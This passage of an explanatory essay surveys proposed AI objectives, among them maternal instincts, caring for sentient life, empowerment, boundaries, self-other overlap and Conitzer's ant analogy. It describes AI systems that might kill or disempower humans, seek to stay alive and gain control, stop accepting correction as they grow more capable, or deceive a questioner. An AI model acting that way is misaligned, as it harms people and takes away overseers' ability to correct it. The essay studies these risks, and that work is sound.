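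In the nematode paradise example, an AI with generous motives fails to recognize humans, or at least to give them enough weight. In most of the other examples, the AI has already identified people correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's preferences affect each other. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might change us in similar ways.

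*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, so these scenarios aren't offered as predictions. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares discusses horses, which survived the loss of their economic usefulness because some humans like having them around. He agrees that an AI that felt this way about humans wouldn't kill them, but he thinks we don't know how to make one feel this way. Even if we did, the example isn't very comforting, because the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

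Several critics think Yudkowsky and Soares's book is too confident. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among them. He asks how human-like an AI's motives need to be for it to be safe, and the answer depends on what the AI is going to do. An AI that remade the world by itself would need to care about people in just the right way, because nobody could correct it afterwards. One that never tried to take over could care about people clumsily, since others could catch its mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, since they consider an AI's willingness to let people fix its mistakes much more important than an exact list of human values. But they think this willingness is hard to maintain as an AI becomes more capable.

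### Caring for sentient life

In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever suggested an AI that cares about sentient life as one item for a short list of ideas that companies could use when building very powerful systems. He thought things might go well for a long time if the first several such systems cared about people or about sentient life generally. Later in the interview, he said that if an extremely powerful system cared for sentient life single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". He therefore also wanted some limit on the power of the most powerful AI, though he wasn't sure how to impose one.

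An AI that followed Sutskever's proposal would first have to detect sentience. If it linked sentience to some feature of computer chips that brains lack, it could devote itself to sentient life and leave humans out. If it found sentience almost everywhere, Patel's worry about AIs outnumbering humans would apply to worms too.

### Maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". According to Fortune (2025), he expected capable AI systems to try to stay alive and gain more control. He chose mothers as the model because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). Hinton also said that most AIs with this instinct wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want us to die.

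That last claim is plausible. A mother offered a pill that would stop her loving her children would probably refuse it because she loves them. But the argument only shows why an AI might keep an instinct it already has, and Hinton said he didn't know how to create one.

Maternal care also depends on recognition. A ewe learns her lamb's smell soon after giving birth and usually drives other lambs away. When a ewe's lamb dies, shepherds dress an orphan in the dead lamb's skin so that she will feed it. Her care is real, but smell determines which lamb receives it. An AI with equally strong instincts could care for whatever matched its idea of a person and push away a child who didn't.

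Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton's idea framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and it isn't obvious that an AI would preserve them by treating people as its babies. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI. That might work while people have something to contribute, but weak agents by definition have little to offer in return.

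*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the worry that AI could spoil people and make them passive. It describes good caregiving as helping others become able to care and to take a meaningful part in life. On this view, an AI that did everything for people would be a bad caregiver even if it never harmed anyone.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes Hinton as answering "Not really" when asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun. Balogh tried to build a small version in which the AI starts as the child and learns to care from a simulated mother. He first proves that a system can't learn care if neither its goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to anyone else, because relabeling harmful outcomes as harmless wouldn't change what it learns. This doesn't apply to language models in the same way,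 because their training text constantly describes what happens to people.

In Balogh's simulated world, people ask for water, and the AI has two steps to bring it. It can also work on its own task for a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the AI can replace it. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, handing it over causes immediate harm. Working on its own task harms nobody at that moment but leaves too little time to replace and deliver the water, so the AI must replace it now. The AI learns to score each action's acceptability from 0 to 1 based on the worst harm that could follow, even if it acted well afterwards.

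The score works as a veto. If any available action scores at least 0.5, the AI may not choose one that scores below 0.5. Multiplying the reward by the score would be unreliable, because a large reward could outweigh a low score. If bringing water earns a reward of 3 and has a score of 1, while ignoring the request earns 100 and has a score of 0.2, the products are 3 and 20, and the AI ignores the request. The veto prevents this however large the reward is. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after the mother had left.

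But Balogh gave the AI a ready-made description of who needed help, how much time was left and whether the water was safe. The experiment therefore tests whether care can survive further training, and provides little evidence about whether an AI would recognize someone in need. Balogh also has no general result on whether the AI would keep the veto if it could remove it, so Hinton's claim about mothers remains untested.

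### Maximizing empowerment

Some researchers want an AI to help people without first working out what they want. One way is to increase their empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens. The formula is

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's action, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and H is again uncertainty in bits. The maximum is taken over every way the person could choose among the available actions. Engineers call this quantity the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a telephone line can carry, with A as the signal sent and S′ as the signal received.

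Suppose a woman in a wheelchair can press a button to open a door. If the door opens exactly when she presses it, her empowerment is 1 bit. If a faulty assistant reverses the result 10% of the time, her empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the assistant reverses the result half the time, her empowerment is 0, because the door opens half the time whether or not she presses the button.

The formula for a person's empowerment doesn't include her goals, so an assistant that maximized it couldn't mistake those goals for their opposite and hold a door shut during a fire. It would keep the door working, whether or not it understood why she might want to leave.

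The assistant does have to be told whose actions to count, and this can affect the people left out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid with walls and movable boxes. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with this assistant and with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids.

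The assistant could hinder the bystander without intending to, for example by moving a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's. Yang and colleagues compare this with a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms and makes it harder for everyone else to work. More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders, and the results depended heavily on the assistant's objective. The simulated people in these very simple worlds couldn't adapt or complain, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often this would happen in an office. But the results do show that an AI can fail to protect people simply because it isn't serving them.

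Adding everyone's empowerment together would include the bystander, but an AI that maximized the total would be indifferent between doubling a prisoner's options from one to two and doubling a billionaire's from a million to two million. If each action has only one possible result, a person who can bring about n different outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment, so either doubling adds 1 bit.

The full formula is also hard to calculate, so Yang and colleagues use a simpler version based on how people actually choose, without taking the maximum. In this version, a person's score can't exceed the uncertainty about their actions. If a man has breakfast with his wife every morning and would never do anything else, his freedom to go elsewhere adds nothing to his score. An AI that maximized this score might prefer him to be less reliable.

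If the detector identified the wrong unit as the agent, the objective could do serious damage. An AI that maximized a company's empowerment would try to make the company able to replace its staff at any moment. Even with the right unit, having more options isn't always good for someone. A toddler with a box of matches can bring about more futures than one without, but is also in more danger.

### Preserving people's ability to choose

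Preserving human agency is a broader goal than giving people options, because it includes their ability to form aims, act on them and change their minds. Sutskever describes how people could lose that ability even if every AI followed its instructions. Each person has an AI that earns money, represents them in politics and writes a short report on what it has done. The person reads the report and says, "Great, keep it up," but no longer takes part. Sutskever's solution, which he says he doesn't like, is for people to become partly AI through brain implants, so that they understand whatever their AIs understand.

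To preserve someone's agency, an AI would have to distinguish a change of mind from damage to the mind. Suppose a woman stops voting after long conversations with her AI. She may have decided, after careful thought, that her vote makes no difference, or the AI may have worn down her interest because politics made her harder to predict. Her behavior could be the same in both cases. A cautious AI might try to keep her exactly as she was, but that would also undermine her agency by preventing her from changing.

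Whether an AI protects the agency of individuals or of humanity as a whole also matters. Humanity as a whole could keep its agency even if a hundred officials made every important decision and everyone else followed their AI's advice. An AI that monitored only humanity's ability to govern itself might not detect that most individuals had lost their agency.

### Respecting boundaries

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the discussion with Christiano and Soares, suggested starting from non-interference. An AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system and let it run. It would then work out which outside influences would not corrupt them. This shifts the emphasis from satisfying preferences to respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin or a country's border.

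Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, has worked on a mathematical definition of boundaries. In a simplified version, V is what is inside a system, B is its boundary and E is everything outside. An outsider respects the boundary if

I(V′; E | V, B) = 0

where V′ is what will be inside at the next moment. Once we know what is inside now and what is happening at the boundary, the outside world tells us nothing more about what will happen inside. For a person, B could include what reaches the eyes and ears. It resembles Krakauer and colleagues' measure of what the environment adds, except that it treats the boundary separately.

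The formula doesn't distinguish good influences from bad ones. A surgeon who removes a tumor cuts through the patient's boundary, while a con man influences his victim only through what she hears. An AI that followed the formula strictly would refuse to perform surgery but could talk people into almost anything. To correct this, the AI would need to understand consent and manipulation, which again raises questions about what people want.

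A boundary around the wrong unit could also protect the wrong thing. An AI that respected the boundaries of cells might refuse to treat cancer, and one that respected the boundaries of households would leave a child with a violent father. Even a boundary drawn tightly around the right unit may not be enough, because people need things from outside it. For example, an AI could build solar panels that blocked the sunlight without touching anyone.

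### Representing oneself and others alike

Sutskever's idea that empathy comes from modeling others with the circuit we use for ourselves has a counterpart in AI training. In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues, at the company AE Studio, tested a method called self-other overlap, which trains a language model to respond with more similar internal activity to pairs of similar prompts, one about itself and one about someone else. They then tested whether the models would lie to a burglar who asked which room contained the more valuable object. In the smallest of their three models, deceptive answers fell from about 74% to 17%.

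The burglar scenario tests honesty, but it's a strange example of protection. A model that treats the burglar's aims like its own directs him to the valuables, which harms the family that owns them. Overlap with one person can harm another, so the AI still has to determine whose interests are at stake.

A second difficulty is that an AI may not mind things that would be terrible for humans. If it didn't object to people pausing it for a month, editing its memory or deleting one of its copies, treating humans as it treated itself could mean doing the same to them. The more the AI differed from humans, the less this kind of empathy would help. The AI would need to understand how people differ from it and care about them anyway.

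The method also depends on what the AI classifies as "others". It might find other AIs the easiest to represent as it represents itself. If its training pairs only compared it with other AIs, it could become very considerate toward them without changing how it treated humans.

### What the ants could ask for

All these objectives would be easier to design if people could tell an AI what to protect. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a much weaker party may be unable to give useful instructions. Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, which in this story means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. The paper presents seven short memoirs by these humans, each following a different rule.

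| What the humans do | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Carry out tasks the ants understand, such as killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and nobody has studied disease |
| Maximize their satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies so that they can spear them |
| Study freely, but act for the ants only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
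| Inform the ants, but never intervene | They can't explain infectious disease to an ant |
| Take only actions that the ants would recognize | They turn infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Do anything except change what the ants hold sacred | The ants are safe but stay on Earth, while humans fill other planets to defend them |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council argues about it and sends some ants into space at nearly the speed of light |

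In every memoir, the humans recognize the ants and are devoted to serving them. But the ants have no concepts for the best and worst things the humans could do to them, so no ant could have asked for an antifungal or forbidden anteater farms. Christiano's advice to ask the beneficiaries would work for bridges and food, but not for antifungals or anteater farms.

In the last memoir, the humans try to solve this by asking what the ants would want if they knew more. Conitzer doubts the question has an answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant. If the council decided to maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own opinion about what is good for ants.

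Comparing humans to ants may exaggerate our weakness. People can learn from explanations, and we can object to whole kinds of actions, such as killing or deceiving us, without knowing how someone might carry them out. Conitzer acknowledges that an AI might surpass us by much less than we surpass ants, in which case we could still usefully take part in decisions with enough effort and help. But he sees no reason to be confident that we can understand everything important.

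Even if we can't imagine an AI's options, we can decide how much freedom to give it. Limiting the humans to actions the ants can recognize might prevent anteater farms, but it would also rule out the antifungal. People could similarly forbid an AI from doing anything to them that they can't understand, and accept that some of them would die of diseases it could have cured.
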